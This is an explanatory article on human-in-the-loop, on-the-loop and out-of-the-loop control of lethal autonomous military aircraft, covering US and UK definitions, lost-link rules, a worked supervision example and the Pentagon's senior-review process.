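# Human-out-of-the-loop and human-on-the-loop lethal autonomy in military aircraft

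## What in, on and out of the loop mean for a collaborative aircraft

Lethal autonomy in military aircraft is the use of machines, in place of people, to choose targets and attack them from the air. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners classify it by a person's role in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the aircraft attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets once activated, and no person can approve or stop the attack.

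Defining "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" has become pressing because air forces are building uncrewed jets to fly and fight beside crewed fighters. Western air forces currently say that a person will decide when these jets use lethal force. The strength of that assurance depends on which arrangement the speaker means, but officers, officials and analysts use the phrases in contradictory ways, especially "on the loop".

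### The aircraft

The new machines are generally called autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs). The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) defines an ACP as any uncrewed vehicle that behaves autonomously and can work with other assets, which is broad enough to include a cheap decoy. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) gives a narrower definition. It was published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which studies air power for NATO but doesn't speak for the alliance. JAPCC's ACP has "mission-level autonomy", meaning that it perceives its surroundings and makes decisions toward an objective without anyone steering it. It also works with a "custodial operator", who may be in a crewed aircraft or at a command post in the air or on the ground. An ACP may look just like a drone or a loitering munition (a small armed aircraft that circles until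 it has a target to dive on), but JAPCC distinguishes it from both because it works actively with crewed aircraft during a mission.

The best-known kind is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an ACP built to fight alongside crewed fighters. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) also lists reconnaissance, bomber, mobility and training versions. CCA is also the name of the US Air Force programme. Anderson, a US Air Force colonel at JAPCC, reported in May 2025 that the service wanted up to 1,000 of these aircraft and that Anduril and General Atomics were competing with prototypes. He reported that the first aircraft should be ready for operations by 2030. Many people still call such an aircraft a "loyal wingman", though the British strategy marks that term as outdated.

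The Royal Air Force (RAF) sorts its ACPs into three tiers by how far it can accept losing one. Tier 1 aircraft are disposable and last one or very few missions. Tier 2 aircraft are "attritable", meaning the RAF expects them to survive the mission but can accept losses. Tier 3 aircraft are survivable, and so valuable that losing one would significantly affect how the RAF fights. JAPCC uses much the same tiers but calls them expendable, attritable and exquisite. The RAF planned to operate Tier 1 aircraft by the end of 2024 and to make Tier 2 aircraft a critical part of its combat air force by 2030.

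These tiers do not measure autonomy, since someone may steer a disposable drone all the way to its target while a survivable jet may fly most of its mission by itself. They are connected to human control indirectly, because a commander who can accept losing an aircraft can send it deep into defended airspace, where enemy jamming makes the radio link to a supervisor least dependable. The RAF wants ACPs that can operate in "disconnected and degraded" conditions. While disconnected, an aircraft has nobody in or on the loop, whatever the arrangement was at take-off.

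### Flying alone and attacking alone

An aircraft can perform some functions by itself and need human permission for others. Holding formation, planning a route around radars and searching an area with sensors are separate functions from choosing a target and releasing a weapon at it, but the phrase "autonomous aircraft" doesn't distinguish between them.

The British strategy takes from NATO a distinction between an automated system, which follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous one, which decides and acts toward a goal within set limits and may do so unpredictably. It then divides autonomy into grades. Under "conditional autonomy", a human operator selects the actions and supervises while the system carries them out. A "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions in conditions that an operator has specified, and a "fully autonomous" one does so in all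 conditions without supervision. None of these grades refers to weapons, and the strategy doesn't use the terms in, on or out of the loop. A jet that found its own way through air defences but could not fire without a pilot's consent would count as highly autonomous on this scale.

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which binds the whole department, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon need only select the target or group of targets. The weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, so under it a reconnaissance ACP could patrol for hours without any human input.

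In practice, identifying targets is close to selecting them. The RAF wants its ACPs to carry automatic target recognition, software that labels what the sensors detect. If the software has marked one object as hostile and ranked it above the others, the pilot who approves the attack is choosing from a list the software made. Under the directive, this still counts as selection by the operator.

### The three arrangements beside the US categories

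A quick way to tell "in the loop" from "on the loop" is to ask what the aircraft does if the person does nothing. It holds its fire if the person is in the loop and attacks if the person is on the loop.

| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
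| Human out of the loop | Activates the system, then has no part | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis from the American law and security policy forum Just Security, is the source of the pairings in the first two rows and presents them as approximate. The American definitions don't mention a loop. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

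This wording dates from January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had kept its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. The wording may change again. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported in June that a presidential memorandum required an updated directive, and Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days.

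The two vocabularies don't match exactly, and some of the differences matter for aircraft. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected its target, even if nobody has contact with it afterwards. The department includes fire-and-forget missiles in this category, even those that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. A person is therefore in the loop when the missile is launched, but soon afterwards nobody may be able to call it back. One selection can also cover several targets, since a "specific target group" may be a particular flight of enemy aircraft.

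The supervised category is also looser than the loop term. A human on the loop, as defined above, can stop the attack, but the American definition requires only that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Read literally, it would include an aircraft whose supervisor could halt it only between the first missile and the second. The definition also sets no minimum for the intervention window, the time between the supervisor's notice of an intended attack and the last moment the attack can be stopped, so even half a second would qualify.

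A supervised weapon is legally a kind of autonomous weapon, and the directive lists it as an example within that definition, not as a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous. This is because an on-the-loop aircraft selects its target before the supervisor gets involved, then attacks unless someone objects in time. If the supervisor is watching another aircraft or the radio has dropped out, the attack goes ahead without a human decision. An armed CCA on an offensive mission is also subject to a special senior approval procedure if it is classed as autonomous, but not if it is purely semi-autonomous.

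### Rival uses of "on the loop"

Anderson uses "human on the loop" differently. He writes that most of the literature describes ACPs that make non-lethal mission decisions by themselves while a "human on the loop" provides the authority for any attack. On the usual definition that person is in the loop, because no attack happens without authorisation, and Anderson himself calls these aircraft semi-autonomous. He then names "human out of the loop" warfare as the next step for which NATO must prepare. In the usual terms, he goes from a person who approves every attack to no person at all, and omits the most likely intermediate stage, in which the aircraft attacks unless somebody stops it.

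An earlier JAPCC essay, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), shifts the meaning of "on the loop" in the opposite direction. It describes a human on the loop as a user with control "only over autonomy planning", and a human in the loop as one with complete control to start or stop the automation. The essay therefore assigns the power to stop the machine, which is what "on the loop" usually means, to "in the loop". Its own "on the loop" is close to what others call out of the loop, where a person sets up the task and the machine carries it out. The essay is about hypersonic weapons and command systems, where the time for a decision shrinks toward zero, which may explain why it leaves only planning to the person.

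The same essay has a clearer pair of terms, which correspond to in and on the loop as defined here. Under "management by consent" the machine waits for the operator's agreement, while under "management by exception" it proceeds and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. Cowen and Williams prefer consent wherever time allows, because it keeps the operator engaged.

A revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 draws another dividing line, based on who initiates an action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as describing an "in the loop" system as one in which "a human initiates actions". The doctrine foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. If a CCA detects an enemy fighter, proposes an attack and waits for the pilot to agree, the machine has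 initiated the action and the human has authorised it. The usual definition puts the pilot in the loop, but the doctrine's wording could be read either way. Responding to the same report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not define the loop or list the decisions.

JAPCC's 2026 paper describes both in-the-loop and on-the-loop constructs as ways to shorten the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, but doesn't define either term. In one of its scenarios, ACPs on NATO's eastern flank shoot down Russian Geran-2 attack drones, engaging hostile targets "as authorised". This phrase could equally mean that a controller clears each shot or that a commander signed an order before take-off.

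Britain and the United States, though close allies, have defined "autonomous" differently. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, cites a since-withdrawn British doctrine publication that required a fully autonomous weapon to understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. Watts considers this standard very high and possibly unattainable. The same publication classed the Phalanx, a naval gun that in its automatic mode can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles, as only "automated". The Phalanx in that mode would be autonomous under the American definition because it selects and engages targets after activation. Watts recommends that Britain move toward the American wording, partly so that the two governments would use the term in the same sense.

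Two coalition allies could each promise "a human on the loop" but field aircraft that the United States would classify differently, one as semi-autonomous and the other as autonomous. If both aircraft lost contact with their controllers, the semi-autonomous one would hold its fire and the autonomous one would shoot.

### Gaps in the American definitions

The American categories are the most exact in official use, and Just Security argues for revising them rather than replacing them. Its main complaint is about the "specific target group", because the size of that group determines how much a semi-autonomous weapon may do on its own. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks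 that supposedly belonged to the formation, the chain of human judgement has arguably broken, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable for an unlawful attack.

Just Security is less persuasive when it says readers must infer the outer limit of a group from the directive's examples. The directive's text excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target", and gives a particular model of aircraft as an example. A pilot who designates four fighters on the radar display and tells the CCA to attack them has selected a group. An order to attack any fighter of a certain model inside a box of airspace does not select a group, so a CCA that carries it out is acting as an autonomous weapon. Fighters can split up and mix with others much faster than tanks can, and the definition does not say how long "those four" remains a valid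 selection once the CCA has lost track of which four they were.

Just Security also objects that autonomy may come to be located outside the weapon. The directive classifies weapon systems one at a time, while AI already advises on, or automates, steps before and after the shot. Anderson sketches a mission in which a reconnaissance ACP finds a target and notifies the pilot of a crewed fighter, who selects it and sends a nearby CCA to attack. If the reconnaissance aircraft instead passed the target straight to the CCA, the CCA would still attack only what it had been told to attack, but it would fail the semi-autonomous test because no operator had selected the target. The definitions do not specify whether the "weapon system" that selected the target would be the CCA, the pair of aircraft or the network between them. Just Security raises a similar doubt about "agentic warfare", the AI company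 Scale AI's term for software that plans, tests and carries out military actions in several steps.

### One drone in more than one class

The Altius 600 and 700, small drones made by Anduril, show why an aircraft's hardware does not determine its class. Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate hunter-killer tactics as a swarm when they run Anduril's Lattice software. They can execute the entire mission cycle by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons in American terms. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, with a person in the loop. If it were set to continue its attack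 after the radio link failed, the person would be out of the loop, even though the airframe, sensors and warhead were unchanged.

The Department of Defense has partly foreseen this. For approval, its directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. A weapon counts as purely semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. Because the test depends on intention, a drone that a force never means to let select its own targets can stay in the semi-autonomous category until somebody changes the orders, even if its software could select them.

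People outside the force cannot easily check which orders apply. Watts and fellow researcher Ingvild Bode catalogued the automated and autonomous functions of air defence systems and loitering munitions around the world, using press releases, factsheets, technical reports and news. Watts concluded that these sources generally do not show whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon, because nobody can use them to verify what the operator did to authorise a strike. His example is the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition that Britain has ordered. Its maker, AeroVironment, says that operators must approve each strike and can call it off, but company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

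## How an air attack runs under each arrangement

Western air forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Whether the supervisor is in, on or out of the loop matters little in the first three steps but a great deal in the last three. Suppose, for example, that the pilot of a crewed fighter is supervising an ACP that is armed with air-to-air missiles and flying some way ahead, looking for enemy aircraft.

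The supervisor could also sit elsewhere. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends control from the cockpit when a mission changes quickly, as in a sweep for enemy fighters, and from a command centre when many forces must follow one plan, as in attacks on supply lines. The US Air Force has chosen to start with cockpits. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the service has ordered two CCA designs into production and that F-22 pilots should be the first to direct them from the air.

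### Find, fix and track

In the find step, the ACP searches an area that a person assigned before take-off or during the flight. Its software points the sensors, discards clutter and reports detections, which appear as new symbols on the pilot's display. Flying the aircraft needs little human attention. In 2022 a US Air Force general told reporters that drones were already fairly good at taking off, landing, planning routes and fuel, and keeping formation (TWZ, *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*). Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that software could one day control the aircraft from engine start to the return home, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

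In the fix step, the software locates and identifies the object. Deciding whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral is called combat identification. The software may compare the object's radar reflection, transmissions and behaviour with stored examples before labelling it. The pilot sees the label and can check it against the fighter's own sensors or ask a command centre. In the track step, the software keeps updating the object's position and speed and shares them with other aircraft.

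During these steps, instructions go out over the data link and tracks come back. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* describes a test in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to adjust the route of an airborne MQ-20 drone, which sent back track data. A track is a few numbers and a label, so it can get through a weak link that would not carry the radar data or imagery it is based on. However, the pilot receives the software's conclusion without most of the evidence.

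All three arrangements work the same way up to this point, although an out-of-the-loop aircraft need not send its tracks to anyone. In all of them, a mistake in identification carries over into the later steps. Browne, Harp and colleagues, writing as test pilots in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, say that sensor displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, and tracks where no aircraft exists. Experienced pilots can tell when a picture is unreliable and look for more information. Browne and colleagues doubt that current AI can do the same, and use this as an argument against autonomous combat aircraft. Display errors also limit what supervision can achieve, because a pilot who knows only what the ACP reports can't tell a wrong label from a right one. To catch the error, the pilot needs an independent source, such as the fighter's own radar or a briefing on where friendly flights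 are.

### Target, engage and assess

In the target step, a person or the software decides which object to attack, chooses a weapon and checks the choice against the rules of engagement (ROE), the orders on when, where and against what a force may use weapons.

With a human in the loop, the ACP sends a request containing the track, the label and perhaps an image, then waits until the pilot's approval comes back over the link. The pilot can also choose a target without waiting for a request. In a 2024 trial covered in TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*, a human battle manager in one aircraft used a touchscreen to assign simulated targets to two AI-controlled jets.

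With a human on the loop, the ACP sends much the same information, but as a notice with a deadline. The pilot has to reply only to stop the attack, so a lost reply has the same effect as consent. With a human out of the loop, the software checks its choice against instructions people loaded beforehand. It may still report what it is about to do, but nobody can act on the report.

CSIS uses "in the loop" more loosely, saying that humans will "still be in the loop" when CCAs attack supply lines, "encoding rules of engagement" where necessary. A person who writes rules into the software before take-off has not approved any particular attack, so that person could be out of the loop on the usual definition.

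In the engage step, the software manoeuvres the ACP into a firing position, calculates the shot and releases the weapon. An in-the-loop pilot may be able to withdraw approval during the manoeuvre, and an on-the-loop pilot can still object. After launch, either can stop the attack only if the missile can receive an order to abort. Boeing (2025) describes an in-the-loop sequence from an Australian missile test. A crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked a target drone, and the aircraft shared the data. An uncrewed MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft, and fired. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a person approved the shot.

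In the assess step, the software looks for signs that the weapon worked, such as an explosion or a track that falls and disappears. If the target seems to have survived, an in-the-loop pilot decides whether to shoot again, unless the original approval covered repeated shots. In an on-the-loop arrangement, the software proposes another shot and the pilot can again object. In an out-of-the-loop arrangement, the software shoots again based on its own assessment. If the aircraft is out of contact, its commander may learn of both shots only after it lands.

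### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed aircraft is programmed to do when its communications fail. Search notes that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact with a pilot, so people know in advance what the machine will do. An armed ACP could have any of these instructions:

- Return to base, or to a place where the link is likely to work again.
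- Hold in a safe area without using weapons.
- Continue against targets that a person has already approved.
- Choose new targets and attack them.

Only the last of these takes the person out of the loop. An ACP that continues to an approved target cannot be recalled, but a person still chose that target. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction for semi-autonomous weapons.

Approval becomes less reliable with time. A bridge will be in the same place an hour later, but a fighter may have turned for home or flown close to a friendly aircraft.

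"Already approved" needs a strict meaning for an on-the-loop aircraft. Suppose the ACP gives notice of an attack and the link fails ten seconds later, while the pilot is still looking at the display. Nobody has approved the target, and the pilot can no longer reject it. If the attack goes ahead, the pilot is out of the loop for that attack, even if the mission orders describe it as supervised. To prevent this, the software would have to cancel every attack that the pilot still had time to stop when the link failed. It would also need a regular signal from the fighter to confirm that the link was working, because the pilot's silence could otherwise mean either that the pilot had no objection or that the link was jammed.

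Search raises a further difficulty because newer software "agents" find their own ways of carrying out a task and may not follow a script. A fixed list of actions may therefore be less useful for predicting their behaviour than it was for older drones. Engineers could still keep the rule for releasing weapons separate from the software that flies the aircraft, so that the software's freedom to choose a route would not extend to choosing targets.

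If ACPs hold their fire when they lose contact with their supervisor, an enemy can stop new attacks by jamming the link. If they can choose new targets by themselves, jamming cuts off the supervisor but does not stop the attacks. A commander whose aircraft keep returning with unused missiles will therefore be under pressure to let them attack without contact.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An ACP and an enemy jet are approaching each other at a combined speed of 600 metres per second. The ACP identifies the jet at a range of 80 km and has to fire by the time the range has fallen to 40 km. The intervention window is the distance closed divided by the closing speed:

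40,000 m ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 67 seconds

This assumes that the notice reaches the pilot immediately and that nobody can recall the missile after launch. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to decide, there is plenty of time for a single target. But the window is sensitive to the range at which the ACP identifies the jet. If the ACP could not identify it until 50 km, the pilot would have only about 17 seconds. Doubling the closing speed would shorten the window less, to about 33 seconds.

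Suppose the pilot supervises four ACPs and each raises one target a minute. At 15 seconds per decision, the four decisions take the full minute, leaving no time for anything else, including flying the fighter. If the targets came exactly 15 seconds apart, the pilot could just keep up. But if one difficult case took 30 seconds, every later decision would be 15 seconds late, with no spare time to catch up. If targets came at random, delays would tend to grow for as long as the pace lasted.

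Deciding on targets from three ACPs would take up 45 seconds of each minute of the pilot's time. By the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and a constant decision time, the pilot would turn to a target an average of 22.5 seconds after an ACP raised it and decide on it after 37.5 seconds. Trevithick reports proposed ratios of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. Eight ACPs raising targets at the same rate would require two minutes of decisions every minute, so the pilot could consider no more than half of the targets.

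Link failures reduce supervision further. Suppose the link works 90% of the time and, when it does, 80% of decisions arrive in time. The pilot then supervises 72% of proposed attacks (0.9 × 0.8). The other 28% go ahead under an on-the-loop rule but not under an in-the-loop rule.

| Of every 100 proposed attacks | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72: link works, decision in time | Pilot decides | Pilot decides | Attack goes ahead |
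| 18: link works, decision too late | No attack | Attack goes ahead | Attack goes ahead |
| 10: link down | No attack | Attack goes ahead | Attack goes ahead |

An air force could prevent the ten attacks made without a link by programming its on-the-loop aircraft to hold fire whenever the link is down. Eighteen attacks would still go ahead unsupervised because the pilot was too busy to consider them in time. In this example, the pilot's workload causes more unsupervised attacks than jamming does, and a perfect link would raise the supervised share only from 72% to 80%.

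Real conditions could be worse, because the calculation averages over a whole mission. Heavy jamming and many targets are likely to occur together in the hardest part of a battle. If the link worked half the time during that part and 40% of decisions came in time, the pilot would supervise only 20% of attacks. A timely decision can also be wrong, and researchers have run separate experiments on how well supervisors catch a machine's errors.

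Whether the 28 attacks should proceed depends on what the targets are. If the software has mislabelled one in twenty, the on-the-loop rule will allow an average of 1.4 unreviewed attacks on the wrong aircraft. The in-the-loop rule will prevent those, but it will also spare an average of 26.6 enemy aircraft, some of which may go on to shoot down crewed aircraft. An air force that attacks only over ocean far from airliners and allies may judge this trade-off differently from one defending a crowded border.

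### The operational case for removing the supervisor

The argument from tempo is that people will become too slow. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, said threats were becoming too fast and complex for people to make decisions in time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He also asked how much self-imposed constraints would limit American effectiveness against adversaries. By July 2026 he had left office and was making a broader claim. If AI became better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He added that the Air Force would have to be confident of this and test whether the software did exactly what its designers intended.

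In *Human-On-the-Loop* (2021), Verney and Vinçotte, both retired French air force officers working for Airbus, defend a narrower exception. They would allow AI to act without human intervention only in exceptional situations defined in advance, such as missile defence or very intense combat, where people can no longer apply sound judgement. Even then, they would require rule-based software, extensive simulation and a limit on how long the AI had control. More generally, they expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop as the pace increases, meaning that a fighter's crew can veto or replace a plan that AI has produced. They are discussing the command of a whole battle, which includes weapon release.

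The worked example supports a narrow exception to supervision better than a general one. A person can judge one approaching jet in 67 seconds but barely in 17, and an incoming missile may allow less time. Speed alone justifies removing the supervisor only when there is too little time for a competent decision. Speed also doesn't ensure that the software has identified the target correctly. Browne and colleagues object that putting more armed aircraft in the sky has little value if those aircraft cannot interpret their surroundings. If they are right about the software, removing the supervisor would lead it to make its mistakes sooner.

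The number of aircraft is a more serious problem, because one crewed fighter may have many ACPs. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick reports that he warned that connecting pilots to everything CCAs can sense risked "drowning people in the data". Cropsey wanted faster and more lethal decisions, but he proposed improving the tools that support the person making them. He argued that complex information should reach that person as a simple and "largely intuitive" choice. His remarks are good evidence that current arrangements would strain a pilot, but not that the pilot should stop deciding.

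The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) argued that how effective CCAs were in combat would depend mainly on how well they teamed with people, and that developers were concentrating too much on mission tasks such as delivering weapons.

To reduce a pilot's workload, CSIS suggests ready-made missions that a flight leader can assign with a single order as the threat changes. In its example, two F-35s are flying with four CCAs each when the leader learns that she faces more enemy aircraft than expected. Instead of directing eight CCAs one by one, she orders them all to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed aircraft pull back to reassess. If her order also let the CCAs fire on any enemy they met, the CCAs would be selecting the targets.

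Another remedy is to give the work to someone with more time. Search says that one person can land only one drone with a joystick but could manage hundreds on patrol in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give a drone one instruction every five minutes. In that time, the four ACPs in the worked example would raise 20 targets. A controller on the ground or in a tanker aircraft could take over, but the signal would usually have farther to travel and would depend more on relays or satellites that an enemy could attack.

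Adding supervisors doesn't help if jamming or radio silence prevents them from communicating with the aircraft. A force may choose radio silence because transmissions can reveal an aircraft's position and undo the benefits of stealth. On-the-loop control still requires communication, because the ACP has to send notice of each attack and the supervisor must be able to answer. The aircraft can attack without communicating only if a person has approved the target beforehand or if it is allowed to choose its own.

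Approval before the mission works well for fixed targets, such as runways and fuel depots. A person has time to think before choosing the target, and the aircraft needs no communication during the attack. Advance approval is much less useful against enemy fighters or mobile missile launchers, whose positions planners may not know before take-off. These are among the targets that a CCA in contested airspace is most likely to meet.

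Better links would reduce the need for autonomy. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes using low-orbit satellites so that communications depend less on any one path, which should make jamming harder. JAPCC calls for NATO links that are difficult to detect or intercept, and for ACPs that keep working when command links are degraded or denied. NATO planners would therefore need lost-link rules even with better radios. In the worked example, raising the link's reliability from 90% to 99% would increase the supervised share from 72% to about 79%.

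A commander can instead let ACPs choose their own targets but restrict where and when they may do so. The order might allow attacks for ten minutes inside a block of airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft have left. The person is still out of the loop for each attack, but these limits leave fewer chances to hit the wrong aircraft. JAPCC wants the alliance to define who has authority over autonomous action in contested environments and which rules of engagement apply. Such an order would need both to be defined.

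The restriction works only if the software obeys the boundary and everyone else stays outside it. Search recalls that in the first live flight to use the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the software's task was to stay within an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and he had to command it onto a planned heading. This was an early test under controlled conditions, so it is weak evidence of how later versions will perform. But an ACP flying at 300 metres per second would cross a 30 km block of airspace in 100 seconds, and could leave it soon after a wrong turn.

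Commanders can also relax such limits gradually. Extending a ten-minute permission to an hour, for example, would require no new aircraft or software. Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* reports that Lieutenant Colonel David Dunwoody, a Canadian military adviser on AI, warned of a "slippery slope" in which people would give AI more control over decades of use. Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril replied that the technology was barely at the crawling stage and had a long way to go before it reached such a slope. Dunwoody's warning, however, is about what people will allow once the software has worked well for years, not what it can do today.

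## What governments' rules allow

American policy does not forbid an air force from taking the supervisor out of the loop. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, senior officials must approve most weapons that would attack without a person's approval, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". In its announcement of the 2023 version, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department described the core of the policy as unchanged.

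### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office behind the directive's 2023 update, wanted clearer language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. People still interpret it differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive doesn't require this. Others believe that it bans autonomous weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects this error in news reports.

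The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. People can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

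A commander who lets an ACP attack for ten minutes inside an emptied block of airspace, as in the earlier example, has exercised judgment over the use of force, although nobody approves the individual shots. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment, so the reviewing officials decide whether this is enough. Outsiders have little basis for predicting their decision, because senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

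The Congressional Research Service uses "human out of the loop" for the directive's autonomous category and contrasts it with "human on the loop," or supervised, weapons. Supervised weapons can still fall under the rules for autonomous ones, and whether they need senior approval depends on their use.

Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

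### Senior review

Three officials must approve the weapon in each review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the review before fielding.

Before development, the officials check the plans and the design, which must allow for human judgment, keep attacks within the intended limits and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training,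 and the force must have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

For the largest acquisition programmes, formal development starts at a fixed decision point, Milestone B. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, so tests, exercises and experiments don't count. An air force could therefore practise on-the-loop attacks with a prototype before officials decide whether to field it.

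Approval covers a particular version and use. The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This could matter a great deal for CCAs, because engineers can change their behaviour through software. The directive does not specify how large a software change must be to require a new review, so a series of modest updates could each seem to fall within the original approval.

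Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or for a particular function, need specific approval to use or modify weapons outside the exempt categories, so they cannot simply switch an aircraft to a more autonomous mode. Each step in the gradual relaxation that Dunwoody fears would therefore need approval, at least if officials recognised it as a new use.

### Exemptions and the waiver

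The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four uses from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or saturation attacks.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which could include some forms of jamming.

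The directive limits all its exemptions for autonomous weapons to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies. An enemy fighter is also equipment, but it usually carries a pilot, and the directive does not explain how the limit applies to crewed vehicles.

The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still meet the judgment standard, pass tests and undergo a legal review, and the department must document why the exemption applies.

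In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the review requirements; the judgment standard and the duty to follow the law of war still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

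### What this means for an ACP

An ACP needs no senior review if the air force intends it to attack only with a human in the loop, no matter how much of the flying and searching it does alone. Adding an autonomous attack mode would require review unless an exemption covered it.

Whether an ACP with a human on the loop needs senior approval depends on its mission. An ACP flying beside a crewed fighter might select an approaching enemy missile and shoot it down unless the fighter's pilot objects. This fits the exemption for defending crewed platforms, which includes "networked" defence from another vehicle. If the same ACP flew ahead to hunt enemy fighters under the same supervision, it would need senior approval, because hunting is not local defence against an attack.

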